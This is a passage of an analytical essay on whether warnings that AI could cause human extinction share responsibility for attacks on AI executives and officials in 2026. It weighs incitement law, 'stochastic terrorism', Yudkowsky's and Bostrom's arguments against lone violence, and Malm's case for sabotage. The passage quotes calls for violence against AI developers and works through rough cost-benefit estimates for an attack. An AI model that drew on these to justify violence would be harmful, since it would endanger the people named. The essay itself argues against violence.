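Nobody on this side sets the argument out formally, though Schachtel comes close. A fair reconstruction is:

1. The warnings say that identifiable people are about to kill everyone.
2. Common morality permits force against someone who is about to kill.
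3. A large audience contains a few people who will put those two thoughts together and act.
4. Speakers can therefore foresee violence, and they share responsibility for it.

The first premise is true of only some warnings. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement accuses nobody, but Stop AI described its protests as an attempt to slow OpenAI down in "their attempted murder of everyone". Guido Reichstadter, its other co-founder, wrote in September 2024 that if people treated AGI developers in proportion to the danger, many would get a bullet in the head. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025. Even when a speaker names nobody, the audience can work out who is responsible, because only a few companies are trying to build superintelligence and their chief executives are famous.

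Ordinary morality allows defensive force only if the threat is imminent, the force is necessary and the harm is not out of proportion. Almost any harm looks proportionate if the alternative is eight billion deaths. Schachtel makes this point when he writes that the movement has "no logical ceiling on justified action", and he asks what believers will do if democracy proves too slow. But the threat must still be imminent and the force necessary. A company that might build something lethal in a few years is not an imminent threat like a gunman taking aim, and killing its chief executive would leave its staff, computers and competitors in place.

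That is a decent reply to the inference, but it doesn't refute the argument against the speakers. The argument holds if only a few listeners draw the inference, and people act on bad inferences too.

Some of the loudest people arguing that belief in the warnings should lead to violence are opponents of the warnings. Mowshowitz collects posts on X in which people tell Eliezer Yudkowsky and others that they would be violent if they believed what they say, and that they are cowards for holding back. One poster asks Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, why she doesn't bomb a data center. The posters mostly want to show that the belief is insincere. But a frightened 20-year-old can read these posts too, and they make the case for violence far more bluntly than PauseAI ever has. If premise four is right, the posters share the responsibility.

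The third premise is almost arithmetic. About 80 million American adults see a high risk of extinction. If one in 40 million of them attacked someone each year, there would be two attacks a year. No wording could reliably reduce the number of dangerous people in an audience that large to zero.

The same calculation works for any grave accusation with a big enough audience, such as that abortion is murder or that health insurers let patients die for profit. It also leaves out the most important number, which is how many attacks the warnings add. Some people who attack an AI company might otherwise have attacked someone else, while others might have done nothing. It would take research to find out whether expecting a catastrophe makes people more violent at all.

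### Foreseeing violence and inciting it

The fourth premise is that people who could have predicted their warnings would lead to violence are partly at fault for it. American law mostly does not accept this inference. Since the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government can punish someone for advocating crime only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. A warning that ends by asking for a treaty falls far short of that standard. According to The AI Daily Brief, the investor Marc Andreessen claimed that people who preach an apocalypse bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence. The claim of legal responsibility would almost certainly fail against an ordinary extinction warning.

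People can be morally responsible for harm even when they aren't legally liable. Wright argues that nobody is morally responsible for acts they neither espouse nor meant to encourage. This seems too generous, because someone who carelessly tells an angry crowd where a hated man lives deserves some blame if the crowd goes there, even if they meant no harm. Wright adds that it is still legitimate to say certain kinds of speech make violence more likely, and to condemn some speech on those grounds. He is correct about this, and it allows people to criticize particular statements without treating the speaker as an accomplice.

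A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected that drunk drivers go to jail for deaths they didn't intend, because the deaths were foreseeable. But a drunk driver kills people directly, while a speaker's words lead to violence only if another person decides to attack. Drunk driving also benefits nobody, whereas a true warning might save many lives.

The four premises leave out whether the warning is true, and responsibility depends heavily on that. Suppose a chemist finds that a factory is about to poison a city's water and warns the public, foreseeing that somebody may threaten the owner. Hardly anyone would blame her for a threat if she had checked her results and stated them carefully, but nearly everyone would if she had made them up. Weiss-Blatt supplies the missing premise by calling the extinction discourse misleading, but she then has to show that it is misleading about AI. An attack isn't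 evidence that the warnings are false, though it can add to the harm they do if they are.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a more moderate view, that it is inappropriate to blame the AI safety community, but that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action. On this view, speakers have a continuing duty to prevent radicalization because the danger is foreseeable. This duty seems to follow from premise three better than shared guilt does, because a group can take precautions against a risk it didn't create.

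### Stochastic terrorism

Critics sometimes call speech of this kind "stochastic terrorism", meaning the use of mass communication to stir up violence that is statistically predictable, though nobody can say who will commit it or when. "Stochastic" means random, and an American blogger gave the phrase its current meaning in 2011.

Insurers have records of millions of houses, though, while the record on extinction warnings contains one accused man, which is too little data to call the violence statistically predictable. The idea is also very hard to test, because each attack seems to confirm it and its supporters can attribute a year without attacks to luck.

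Scholars disagree about whether the term requires the speaker to intend the violence. A definition that doesn't require intent covers almost any harsh criticism of a public figure, including the New Yorker's reporting on Altman. Requiring intent means someone has to prove it, and "incitement" would already describe many of those cases. Another objection is that terrorism ordinarily means violence, so the label uses the same word for a speech and a bombing.

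The accusation also follows party lines. Tenobrus, an X user whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the term "stochastic terrorism" unfalsifiable and notes that the left has used it against Republicans and the right against people protesting immigration raids. Another user replied, "who will rid me of this troublesome priest", words traditionally attributed to Henry II of England shortly before four of his knights killed Archbishop Thomas Becket in 1170. Tenobrus answered that this was plain incitement. But the king's words contain no order, and he could have denied meaning anything by them. People who defend the idea of stochastic terrorism worry about this sort of speech, and they are right that it can be dangerous.

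Reichstadter's remark about bullets resembles it, but most extinction warnings don't, because they describe a danger and call for a law. Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt essay doesn't use the term, which makes her argument clearer.

### Three demands that people run together

Some critics want people to stop warning that AI could end humanity. Shoshana Weissmann wrote on X that those "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to the violence and that it had to stop. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The AI Daily Brief, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch objects more narrowly to activism by non-experts. He argues that it now adds little, because experts already discuss the risk, and that the violent outbreaks it leads to do great harm.

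Asking people who believe AI could cause human extinction to stop saying so is asking a lot. They would have to keep quiet about what they consider the greatest danger in history to reduce the risk of attacks that have so far killed nobody in the cases CSIS examined. The request makes sense only if the chance that they are right is tiny, and people disagree about whether it is.

Other critics ask for a calmer tone, including Altman in his statement and Abrams (2026) in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. Abrams opens with a documentary trailer in which someone says they know people who work on AI risk and don't expect their children to reach high school.

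Tone is hard to separate from content here. Ball objects to certainty, but a speaker who puts the chance of extinction at 95% would mislead people by calling it "a possible risk". Speakers can drop the anger, though. *You can’t trust violence*, a post on the forum LessWrong that urges the movement to stay nonviolent, also says that AI companies are "recklessly and criminally endangering all of us". That sentence would lose very little information without the word "criminally".

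The third demand is to leave individuals out of the warnings. Mowshowitz makes a careful version of this demand. He asks people to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", even if they think the words are accurate, and to stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He would keep the claim that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, because it describes cause and effect rather than assigning moral blame.

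This demand is the easiest of the three to meet and the best targeted. It weakens the first premise, and a listener learns nothing about AI from hearing Altman called a murderer. Banning names altogether would be a mistake, because reporters can't investigate a chief executive without naming him, and voters need to know who is lobbying their representatives. A ban would also do little to hide people as well known as the heads of AI companies. But readers don't need an executive's home address or a picture of his house. The San Francisco Standard printed both for Altman after the April 12 gunfire, according to a complaint that Mowshowitz reproduces.

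### Warnings from the people who build AI

If people who warn of extinction are responsible for violence that follows, AI companies share that responsibility. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he and two rival chief executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. The journalist Casey Newton writes in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* that Altman and his fellow chief executives have spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* adds that the same executives are now telling everyone else to calm down.

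This shows that OpenAI's position is inconsistent, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a critic of the warnings can agree that OpenAI is inconsistent. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* agrees, and calls Altman "Exhibit A" of what it terms AI panic marketing.

Warnings from executives may even be more inflammatory than warnings from activists. An activist who says that AI could kill everyone has to persuade people that the danger is real and that developers know about it, whereas an executive who gives the same warning concedes both points and keeps developing AI. Reichstadter made this kind of argument in his remark about bullets, when he accused developers of knowingly endangering humanity.

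Executives also spread fears unrelated to extinction. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman predicted that it would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months. Angelo suggests that such statements may help justify the companies' high valuations, which gives executives a motive to exaggerate, one that most protesters lack.

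But if executives stopped warning people, the public would no longer hear from those who know the systems best. A company with something to hide could also cite the threat of violence as a reason to say nothing. Anyone who wants the warnings to end for safety's sake would have to ask Altman to stop too, since he wrote, hours after someone attacked his home, that people were right to be afraid.

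## The view that the warnings are right and violence is wrong

Many people who warn that AI could cause human extinction also say that nobody should attack an AI company or its staff. People who taunt them on X see this restraint as a sign of insincerity or cowardice. Campaigners have several replies, some much more convincing than others.

### "If you believed it, you would be violent"

The challenge predates the argument about AI. In about 2007 the British novelist John Lanchester called it "strange and striking" that climate activists had committed no acts of terrorism. He wondered whether they were too nice and too educated, or whether even the most worried of them couldn't quite believe in climate change. In *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021), the climate scholar Andreas Malm named this "Lanchester's paradox" and argued that activists should start destroying property.

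In 2023, a commenter made a similar remark about AI under LessWrong's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article for TIME. The commenter wrote that nearly everyone will agree that Yudkowsky's proposals are deranged if the risk of extinction is about 1%, but that at 50% or more "we all become Butlerian Jihadists". The commenter probably meant that people would support a ban. Moreno-Gama's username was almost the same phrase, but he could have taken it from *Dune* rather than from this comment.

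Yudkowsky's longest reply is *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay he published after the attack on Sam Altman's home. In it he argues against the assumption that desperate people ought to be violent. His example is a parent whose child has cancer, who may be as desperate as anyone but can't cure the child by killing puppies.

One reader objected that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has something to do with AI. The reader suggested instead comparing the attacker to someone who kills smokers to stop a daughter's cancer from coming back. This analogy is better because it keeps the attacker's mistake, which is to attack something connected with the problem when doing so changes nothing.

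Yudkowsky also compares the fear of AI with the fear of nuclear weapons in 1945. People who expected a nuclear war if every country got the bomb didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they meant it, and it would be odd to conclude from this that they were bluffing.

The challenge therefore works only if violence would help. If it wouldn't, staying peaceful isn't evidence of whether a campaigner is sincere. Other behavior, such as Wynd Kaufmyn's willingness to risk jail for blocking OpenAI's door, can be evidence.

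### Whether an attack could stop AI

Yudkowsky thinks violence wouldn't help, mainly because AI companies and their staff are replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the lab down tomorrow, Google would fire him and appoint someone else. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. If one researcher died before making a discovery, another would make it a few months later. Nvidia sells every AI chip it can produce, so if one AI company went under, its rivals would buy its share.

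AI researchers use the same argument, that removing one person changes nothing, to excuse staying in their jobs. Yudkowsky accepts that it is true, whether or not it excuses them. This is uncomfortable for his own side, because it implies that one person's resignation changes nothing either, and neither does a sit-in that closes one office for a morning. Another reader thought he went too far in treating local efforts as pointless.

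He contrasts AI with causes in which small victories add up. A campaigner who stops one coal-fired power plant leaves the world a little cooler, and an opponent of abortion who gets one state to ban it may think that 1,000 fewer abortions a year is a solid achievement. But he thinks shutting down 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die slightly later.

But "slightly later" is a concession. As another reader pointed out, an act that doesn't help at all is different from one that helps less than peaceful alternatives. Even a short delay could look valuable to someone who expects eight billion deaths, so the strategic case against violence also has to include the harm an attack would do.

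According to Yudkowsky, violence would do harm mainly by making it harder to reach the kind of international agreement that might work. A ban has to apply everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in Ohio too. Getting such a ban means persuading governments that distrust each other and voters who have never thought about the subject. Violence would scare and offend them, and he thinks their fear would be justified.

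A small amount of political damage could outweigh the benefit of delaying superintelligence. Suppose an attack delayed it by a week, a gain of about 150 million years of life across eight billion people, but also lowered the chance of a lasting treaty by a tenth of a percentage point. If people have 40 years left to live on average, the expected loss is 320 million years, more than twice the gain. These numbers are invented, and nothing in the public record suggests that the San Francisco attack delayed OpenAI's work by even a day.

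Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect such damage even when campaigners condemn an attack. He says it makes sense for a society to penalize a faction that seems to benefit from violence, because leaders could otherwise send out assassins and then disown them. This practice also lets a movement's enemies harm it by goading an unstable person into an attack. He also claims that violence is worse at achieving political goals, but he cites no study, and his readers disputed the claim.

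He is less convincing about the people who taunt campaigners for being peaceful. He argues that they must expect violence to help their own side, or they would be afraid of provoking it. But someone jeering on X may just be enjoying himself, or may not expect anyone to listen. Even a taunter who expects an attack to help his side could be wrong.

An attacker might also want to send a message rather than stop the technology. One of Yudkowsky's readers compared unlawful violence to a hunger strike, which shows how serious the protester is. But a hunger striker puts only himself at risk. Another reader said that firebombing a house might signal conviction, but the public could also conclude that the attacker and everyone who shares his fears are insane.

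All of these strategic replies weaken as hope of a treaty fades. One reader asked Yudkowsky what people should do when the law refuses to act. Another noted that the world agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis. If no treaty is coming, an attack can't do much harm to the chances of one. People who have given up on politics, whom campaigners most need to dissuade, may then see only that an attack might delay AI development.

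### Malm's case for sabotage

Malm's book contains the most developed argument that a movement facing a catastrophe should damage property. He writes that climate activists have protested peacefully since the first UN climate summit in Berlin in 1995, while annual carbon dioxide emissions have risen by about 60%. He cites research finding that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a worldwide ban on new devices that emit carbon dioxide and the early retirement of many existing ones. No government seems willing to do this, so he wants the movement to "announce and enforce the prohibition" itself by sabotaging such devices.

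He doesn't expect saboteurs to dismantle the energy system, an idea he calls a pipe dream. Their role would be to scare investors away from new fossil fuel projects and cause enough disruption that states eventually complete the transition. Upping the Anti's *We Will Behave Calmly and Carefully*, a sympathetic essay, stresses that he still wants peaceful mass protest to come first, with sabotage as an addition.

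Malm relies heavily on history, especially that of the British suffragettes, and even people who share many of his aims have criticized this part of his case. Haynes, in *Forget the Pipelines*, accuses him of bad history. Brian Martin, in *Is sabotage needed to save the Earth?*, thinks the book has the elements of a powerful case for sabotage but doesn't succeed in making one.

Some of Malm's reasoning applies to AI at least as well as to the climate. He observes that most earlier movements rebelled because people had already endured too much, whereas climate activists are partly responding to a forecast, which gives them a deadline. People who fear extinction from AI are responding almost entirely to a forecast, and some of them expect it to come true within a few years. Malm and Yudkowsky both think that only states can fully solve the problem, but they disagree about whether destruction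 would make states more or less likely to act.

But the argument depends on features of climate change that AI doesn't share. Each ton of carbon dioxide that isn't emitted does some good, so a campaign that mostly fails still helps a little. On Yudkowsky's account, a campaign against superintelligence that mostly fails has no such benefit, because one successful project is enough to kill everyone. Wrecking a machine also leaves the knowledge of how to build AI intact.

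Malm's point about investors applies better to AI. A company might hesitate to put billions of dollars into a building that people kept damaging. Even if one building matters little, the aim of damaging it is to affect decisions about all of them. But the money can go to a different state or country. A climate campaign that displaced half of the investment and prevented the other half would be a success, but for someone who thinks that a data center anywhere can end the world, the same result would at best delay the danger.

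Malm also writes after 25 years of climate summits, while PauseAI has existed only since 2023, so the pause movement can hardly claim to have exhausted lawful protest. He proposes destroying equipment, and that proposal does not support killing an executive.

### Treaties, airstrikes and private bombs

Critics who think that Yudkowsky advocates violence usually point to one passage in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2023. The article calls for a shutdown of all large clusters of chips used to train AI, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the shutdown agreement builds a cluster, Yudkowsky writes, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also says that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training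 runs.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his policy might start. That is a fair description, and how bad it sounds depends almost entirely on how likely you think the danger is. Vivek Haldar complains in *AI doomers will doom us* that a body outside democratic and judicial control would enforce the policy, with the power to decide which human activities are too dangerous to allow. Yudkowsky later answered that the world has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a global tyranny, and that most people would never notice a ban on building superintelligence.

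In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the article, three years before the San Francisco attack, one commenter supported the policy but warned that an enforceable treaty didn't make it "open season" for other extreme-sounding ideas. Another commenter noticed that the passage covers countries that never signed the treaty.

A treaty ordinarily binds only the states that join it, which is a serious problem for the claim that the strikes would simply enforce the law. Bombing a country that refused to join would look much more like an act of war than like police work, even if it were necessary. Yudkowsky's example in the 2026 essay is a North Korean data center. He would have diplomats tell the country's leaders that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the data center with conventional weapons if it doesn't shut down.

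He says he wrote so bluntly to prevent a war. In his view, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he misread Britain's polite warnings, and Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait after a similar misunderstanding. A reader corrected some of the details about Hitler, but the general point still holds, because a threat can only deter someone who knows about it.

Yudkowsky is angry at opponents who claim he called for "bombing datacenters", words he says he never used. He has a point, since the shortened version leaves out the treaty and the states, and without them it could describe an attack by one man with a truck bomb. He also says that critics fabricated a quote about "nuking" data centers, but they had exaggerated something he really said. One of his readers reproduced an earlier interview in which he had imagined the United States and China signing a treaty that involved the use of nuclear weapons.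 Another reader added that he has since apologized for that example and taken it back.

He distinguishes the airstrike from the firebomb by arguing that lawful force is supposed to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". You can find out what tax you owe, pay it and never meet an armed officer. Lawful force also comes from only a few sources, such as the country, the state and the city, whose rules an ordinary person can learn. Nobody can keep track of every stranger who might decide to firebomb them over their job. He admits that predictable force can still be terribly unjust, and claims only that people can live with it more easily.

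Malm's proposal is a good test of this distinction. If saboteurs announce that they will wreck every new device of a certain kind, their force is predictable, and investors can avoid it by putting their money elsewhere. But the force does not come from a short list of sources. If climate activists may enforce a prohibition that no legislature has passed, so may people who object to abortion clinics, vaccines or mosques, and there is no limit to what might get someone attacked.

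Some readers thought that Yudkowsky trusted states too much. One cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I, arguing that the rebels were more faithful to the country's norms than the king was. The example shows that governments don't always act according to rules. However, it does little to justify violence by a lone actor, because Parliament was an institution with its own rules.

Someone can therefore favor an enforced treaty and oppose private attacks without contradiction, just as most people favor police and oppose lynching. The airstrike on a country outside the treaty needs a separate justification, probably self-defense.

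### Rules for people who feel certain

In 2008, years before anyone attacked an AI executive, Yudkowsky argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* that a person who feels justified in killing for the greater good should distrust the feeling. He describes people as running on "corrupted hardware", meaning brains that evolution has shaped to find selfish acts noble. His main example is the revolutionary who sincerely believes he would rule better than the current rulers, takes power and is corrupted by it. Yudkowsky therefore proposes the rule "do not murder even for the good of the tribe."

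The rule deliberately makes no exception for murder that helps the tribe. Such an exception would make it useless, because everyone tempted to murder for a cause thinks that the murder would help. A lone attacker may gain no power, but he might gain fame and feel like a hero, which could distort his judgment in much the same way as the prospect of power.

Unlike the strategic arguments, this one doesn't weaken as the stakes rise. The rule forbids an attack whether someone is 60% or 99% sure it would save the world, because that certainty is itself a sign that their reasoning may be faulty. The argument also doesn't depend on any hope of a treaty.

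Yudkowsky still defends the rule by its results. He calls this consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their outcomes, "at one meta-level up". He thinks people who follow the rule do better overall than people who judge each case for themselves. He also says that a well-designed AI, free from this corruption, might be right to kill one person to save five. A determined reader could reply that human extinction is an exception the rule wasn't designed for. The rule's defenders can answer that everyone who has killed for a cause thought his case was the exception. But to accept that answer, the reader has to trust statistics about other people over his own reasoning, which is hard for someone who is frightened.

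Other objections to violence don't depend on its results. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) calls the firebombing "utterly indefensible", which rules it out even if it would work. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the group exists because everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family. On this view, people's right not to be killed is the reason both to oppose extinction and not to attack Altman.

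After the attack, some people thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on the argument that violence "wouldn't work". One reader described Twitter exchanges in which people asked whether terrorism would be worth it if it did work. Yudkowsky denied saying it would be and linked to the 2008 essay. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he explains that a moral argument would persuade only some readers, whereas the practical one should persuade everybody.

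Giving a potential attacker only one argument against violence is risky. Someone who hears only that violence would fail may look for a plan that might succeed, while someone who hears only that it is evil may answer that letting eight billion people die is worse. There is no reason to leave out either argument, and Yudkowsky's essay does end by saying that he wants to save everyone, "Sam Altman too".

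### The unilateralist's curse

A mathematical argument gives people another reason to distrust their own judgment, even if their brains aren't corrupted. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, thinking they could do little harm. Plenty of other people could have brought in rabbits and hadn't, but one person's misjudgment was enough to give Australia one of its worst pests.

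*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when several people want to do good and any one of them can take some step without the others' consent. Each makes an honest guess about whether the step would help. If it would do harm, most of them may see that, but the one who most overestimates its benefit will go ahead. Auctions have a similar problem. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

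If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of wrongly approving a harmful act, the chance that at least one of them approves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose that 10,000 people fear extinction from AI, and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly judging violence to be justified. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%, and on average ten of them will make it.

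Real people don't judge independently, because they read the same forums and copy each other's mistakes. The errors therefore come in clusters, so nobody might make them in one year and 50 people might in another. Judging that violence is justified is also very different from committing it.

A person considering an attack should therefore ask why thousands of others with the same fears and the same information have decided against it. The most likely explanation is that he has made a mistake. This argument is weaker if the others are holding back only because they fear prison, as people who call them cowards believe. But campaigners such as Yudkowsky have published their reasons for opposing violence, and fear of prison isn't one of them.

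Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can discuss the matter with the others first, or set a higher threshold for acting, on the assumption that their own estimate of the action's value is probably the most optimistic in the group. When neither is practical, they can defer to laws or to a vote while keeping their own opinion, or, in the paper's slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought". Someone who fears extinction would then obey the law while continuing to believe and say that AI will kill everyone.

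Bostrom and colleagues discuss an obvious drawback of the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that he shouldn't. If he had followed the principle and imagined a vote among those people, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not support conformity, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on LessWrong, emphasizes that concession. But Ellsberg published documents, and showing that whistleblowers and scientific mavericks have often been right doesn't show that assassins have. The curse is also worse when nobody can undo the act.

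People who fear superintelligence can also use the curse as an argument against the AI companies. In the paper's model, if four agents each have about a one in six chance of misjudging a harmful project, at least one of them will start it about half the time. If building superintelligence would be a disaster, one company that fails to realize this could cause it, even if the others hold back.

### Whether to keep quiet

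The same calculation supports critics who say that violence is foreseeable. A speaker who persuades 10,000 people that extinction is near, and who accepts the 0.1% figure, can't claim to be surprised when one of them decides that violence is justified. But speakers can lower that figure. If clear opposition to violence cut each person's chance to 0.001%, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 would make that decision would fall to about 10%. With a million listeners, the chance would return to 99.995%, so a growing movement has to become more careful to keep the overall risk from rising.

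Yudkowsky accepts that leaders have some responsibility to ask their followers to behave, and says that they do ask. He thinks this is about as much as anyone can reasonably demand, because any large population includes some mentally ill people. He rejects the idea that important speech should be "held hostage to the whim of any madman". The advocacy groups' own codes of conduct go further than asking followers to behave.

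He applies this to his opponents too, saying that people who claim extinction warnings logically require violence have a right to state what they believe. His position is consistent, and a critic who wants campaigners to be silent would have to explain why the people making that claim should be allowed to continue.

He defends the warnings mostly by weighing their benefits against their risks. He claims that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could in theory have done as much damage as a hostile state, because it can find serious security flaws in every major operating system and browser. He argues that criticism of such a technology is very valuable, and that the risk of someone reacting violently is too small a reason to give up that criticism. Like the demand for silence, this reasoning depends on how likely the warnings are to be true.

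Another version of this reply doesn't depend on results. A doctor who finds a fatal illness should tell the patient, even if the patient may lash out at somebody, because people are entitled to know about threats to their own lives. Even Abrams, who wants a calmer tone, agrees that AI leaders must be open about the risks.

If the case for speaking rests on its benefits, it also matters whether anyone listens, and Yudkowsky offers one small piece of evidence that people do. When people asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centers, he told them that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from a data center abroad. The proposal's backers later added limits on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules, though he says only that his words "plausibly" contributed to the change.

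## The view that grievance and blocked politics drive violence

Some scholars of political violence think people turn violent over AI mainly because it has harmed them or seems about to, and because nobody in power appears willing to act. They think the debate over extinction warnings overlooks most of the problem. If they are right, toning down the warnings would do little to prevent violence, but regulating AI and giving people's complaints a fair hearing might help a lot.

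### From grievance to attack

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, set out the fullest version of this view in an April 2026 study for the *CTC Sentinel*, a counterterrorism journal at West Point. He asks how AI is changing society and whether those changes give people reasons to attack. Terrorism researchers had mostly asked how terrorists might use AI.

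He describes three kinds of grievance. Economic grievances concern lost jobs, wealth that flows to a few companies, and the strain data centers put on towns' water and electricity. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, finds much the same complaints in anti-AI commentary, often alongside the complaint that local officials don't care. Political grievances arise when governments fail to control AI, or use it to watch people and select military targets. Personal grievances range from loneliness and the loss of a skilled trade to direct injury, such as the suicide of someone who had come to depend on a chatbot. After such a suicide, the person with the grievance is likely to be a parent or partner.

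Veilleux-Lepage also describes what he calls the accountability gap, in which AI systems spread a decision across so many people and machines that nobody clearly made it. Suppose a benefits office's software turns down a disabled woman's claim. The clerk can't override the software, the office only bought it, and the engineers who wrote it have never heard of her. Veilleux-Lepage thinks her anger will persist even if she can't find anyone to blame, and that it may shift to a visible target, such as a famous chief executive, a local official or a building.

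The speed of AI adoption makes this worse. Companies and the public have taken up AI in two or three years, while courts, regulators and retraining programs take longer to adapt. "There isn't time for people to build resilience," Veilleux-Lepage says in AlterNet. A few people who see no lawful way to get redress may look for an unlawful one.

Hundreds of millions of people have grievances like these and only a handful stand accused of attacking anyone, so grievance alone cannot explain the violence. Veilleux-Lepage accepts this. He claims only that grievance is a necessary condition, and that a few aggrieved people then radicalize in the ordinary way. But his three kinds of grievance are so broad that almost everyone has at least one, so the condition rules out hardly anybody. The framework is more useful if it predicts where violence will happen. It seems to predict more violence where the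 harm is visible and officials have refused to listen, which researchers could check.

McCabe's CSIS study relies on the same idea, that violence becomes more appealing when peaceful means seem closed. This can happen even when the political process is working, if people feel shut out of it.

### Kaczynski's readers and the "AI evangelists"

Mauro Lubrano puts more weight on ideas. His book *Stop the Machines* treats anti-technology extremism as a current within several ideologies, including anarchism, radical environmentalism and eco-fascism, which mixes environmentalism with racism. Ted Kaczynski is the canonical author of anti-technology extremism. At a George Washington University event covered by The National, Lubrano said Kaczynski is more popular now than when he was sending bombs. On social media, young people who know little about his crimes share quotes attributed to him.

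A shared quote can give an unhappy person a ready-made explanation in which technology itself is the enemy, even though sharing it commits nobody to anything. This explanation is probably the main thing online communities add to a private grievance. Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage disagree about attackers' backgrounds, and the difference matters to the police. If Lubrano is right, attackers will usually have spent time among people who share these ideas, and investigators can look for the ideas. Veilleux-Lepage expects more attackers without that background, who would be much harder to notice.

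Jordyn Abrams, who earlier called for less apocalyptic language, combines the two approaches. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) argues that AI has turned hostility to technology into a worldview that can contribute to violence on its own. She says the trend is accelerating, but her evidence is three incidents in about two months.

One of the three is the alleged plot against the UFC event at the White House. According to Abrams, an affidavit alleges that one suspect had been in contact with a group that worried, among other things, about "data centers taking up all the water in communities". The group's complaint is weak evidence of a motive for the plot. The National reports that the Justice Department does count opposition to data centers among the motives, which is a stronger claim but still an allegation. Extremists tend to have many complaints, and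 as data centers become unpopular, more extremists will complain about them.

Veilleux-Lepage also blames the industry's own language. He told the Washington audience that some people's desperation "comes from the AI evangelism", meaning executives' claims that AI is inevitable and will change everything. Someone who believes nothing can stop the technology has no reason to vote or sign a petition about it.

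This argument reverses the usual complaint about the pause movement. Campaigners who ask for a treaty at least tell frightened people that something lawful could work, whereas an executive who calls AI inevitable implies that nothing lawful will work. But some extinction warnings also leave people with very little to do, because they say that only a treaty can save us and that no government will ever sign one.

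The claim about inevitability is plausible, but it is an expert's opinion from a panel discussion, and he didn't compare people who had heard such talk with people who hadn't. Such talk might just as easily produce resignation, since people rarely fight what they believe they can't change. The San Francisco case doesn't support the claim very well. Moreno-Gama allegedly asked others to join him in killing AI executives, which makes sense only if he thought someone could still stop them.

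### How well the view fits the two April attacks

The Indianapolis shooting looks like the kind of attack this view predicts, because it came five days after opponents of a data center lost a zoning fight.

Even here, one part of the framework, the accountability gap, does not help explain the shooting. There was no such gap, because Ron Gibson had backed the project in public and a commission had voted on it, so whoever fired the shots knew whom to blame. Veilleux-Lepage could reply that people angry about AI in general target visible figures like Gibson, but then the theory predicts attacks on officials whether or not anyone can tell who is responsible.

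The experience of losing a political fight fits this view, but five days is a short time to give up on politics. Opponents of a zoning decision can often sue, appeal or vote against the councilman at the next election, so the shooter had not run out of options. Abrams also writes as if the shooter was one of Gibson's constituents, with a stake in the decision. That is only an assumption, since police had made no known arrest as of October 24, 2026.

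The attack on Altman's home fits this view less well. Nothing public suggests that AI had put Moreno-Gama out of work, raised his electricity bill or hurt anyone close to him. The document police say they found is about extinction. Veilleux-Lepage counts this fear among the political grievances, but says it differs from the others because the harm hasn't happened yet.

That difference makes it hard to explain the attack without the warnings. A woman who loses her job to software knows it without reading about it, but a man in a Houston suburb can learn that AI might kill everyone only from other people, or by working it out from what they have written. So the grievance view can explain his attack only if extinction warnings gave him the grievance. If his lawyer is right that he was psychotic, social conditions may explain even less.

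The point about blocked politics is more helpful. Abrams observes that democracy is slow, and that someone who expects a catastrophe may feel they have to take matters into their own hands. Moreno-Gama's message that "it's time to actually act" would fit this. But he posted it on the server of a group that organizes marches and lobbying, so lawful options were available to him. If he rejected them, he presumably thought they wouldn't work in time.

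Researchers can test the theory only if they measure how open politics was without using the violence as evidence. If they took the attacks as proof that both attackers felt shut out, every attack would confirm the theory.

### Were peaceful means available?

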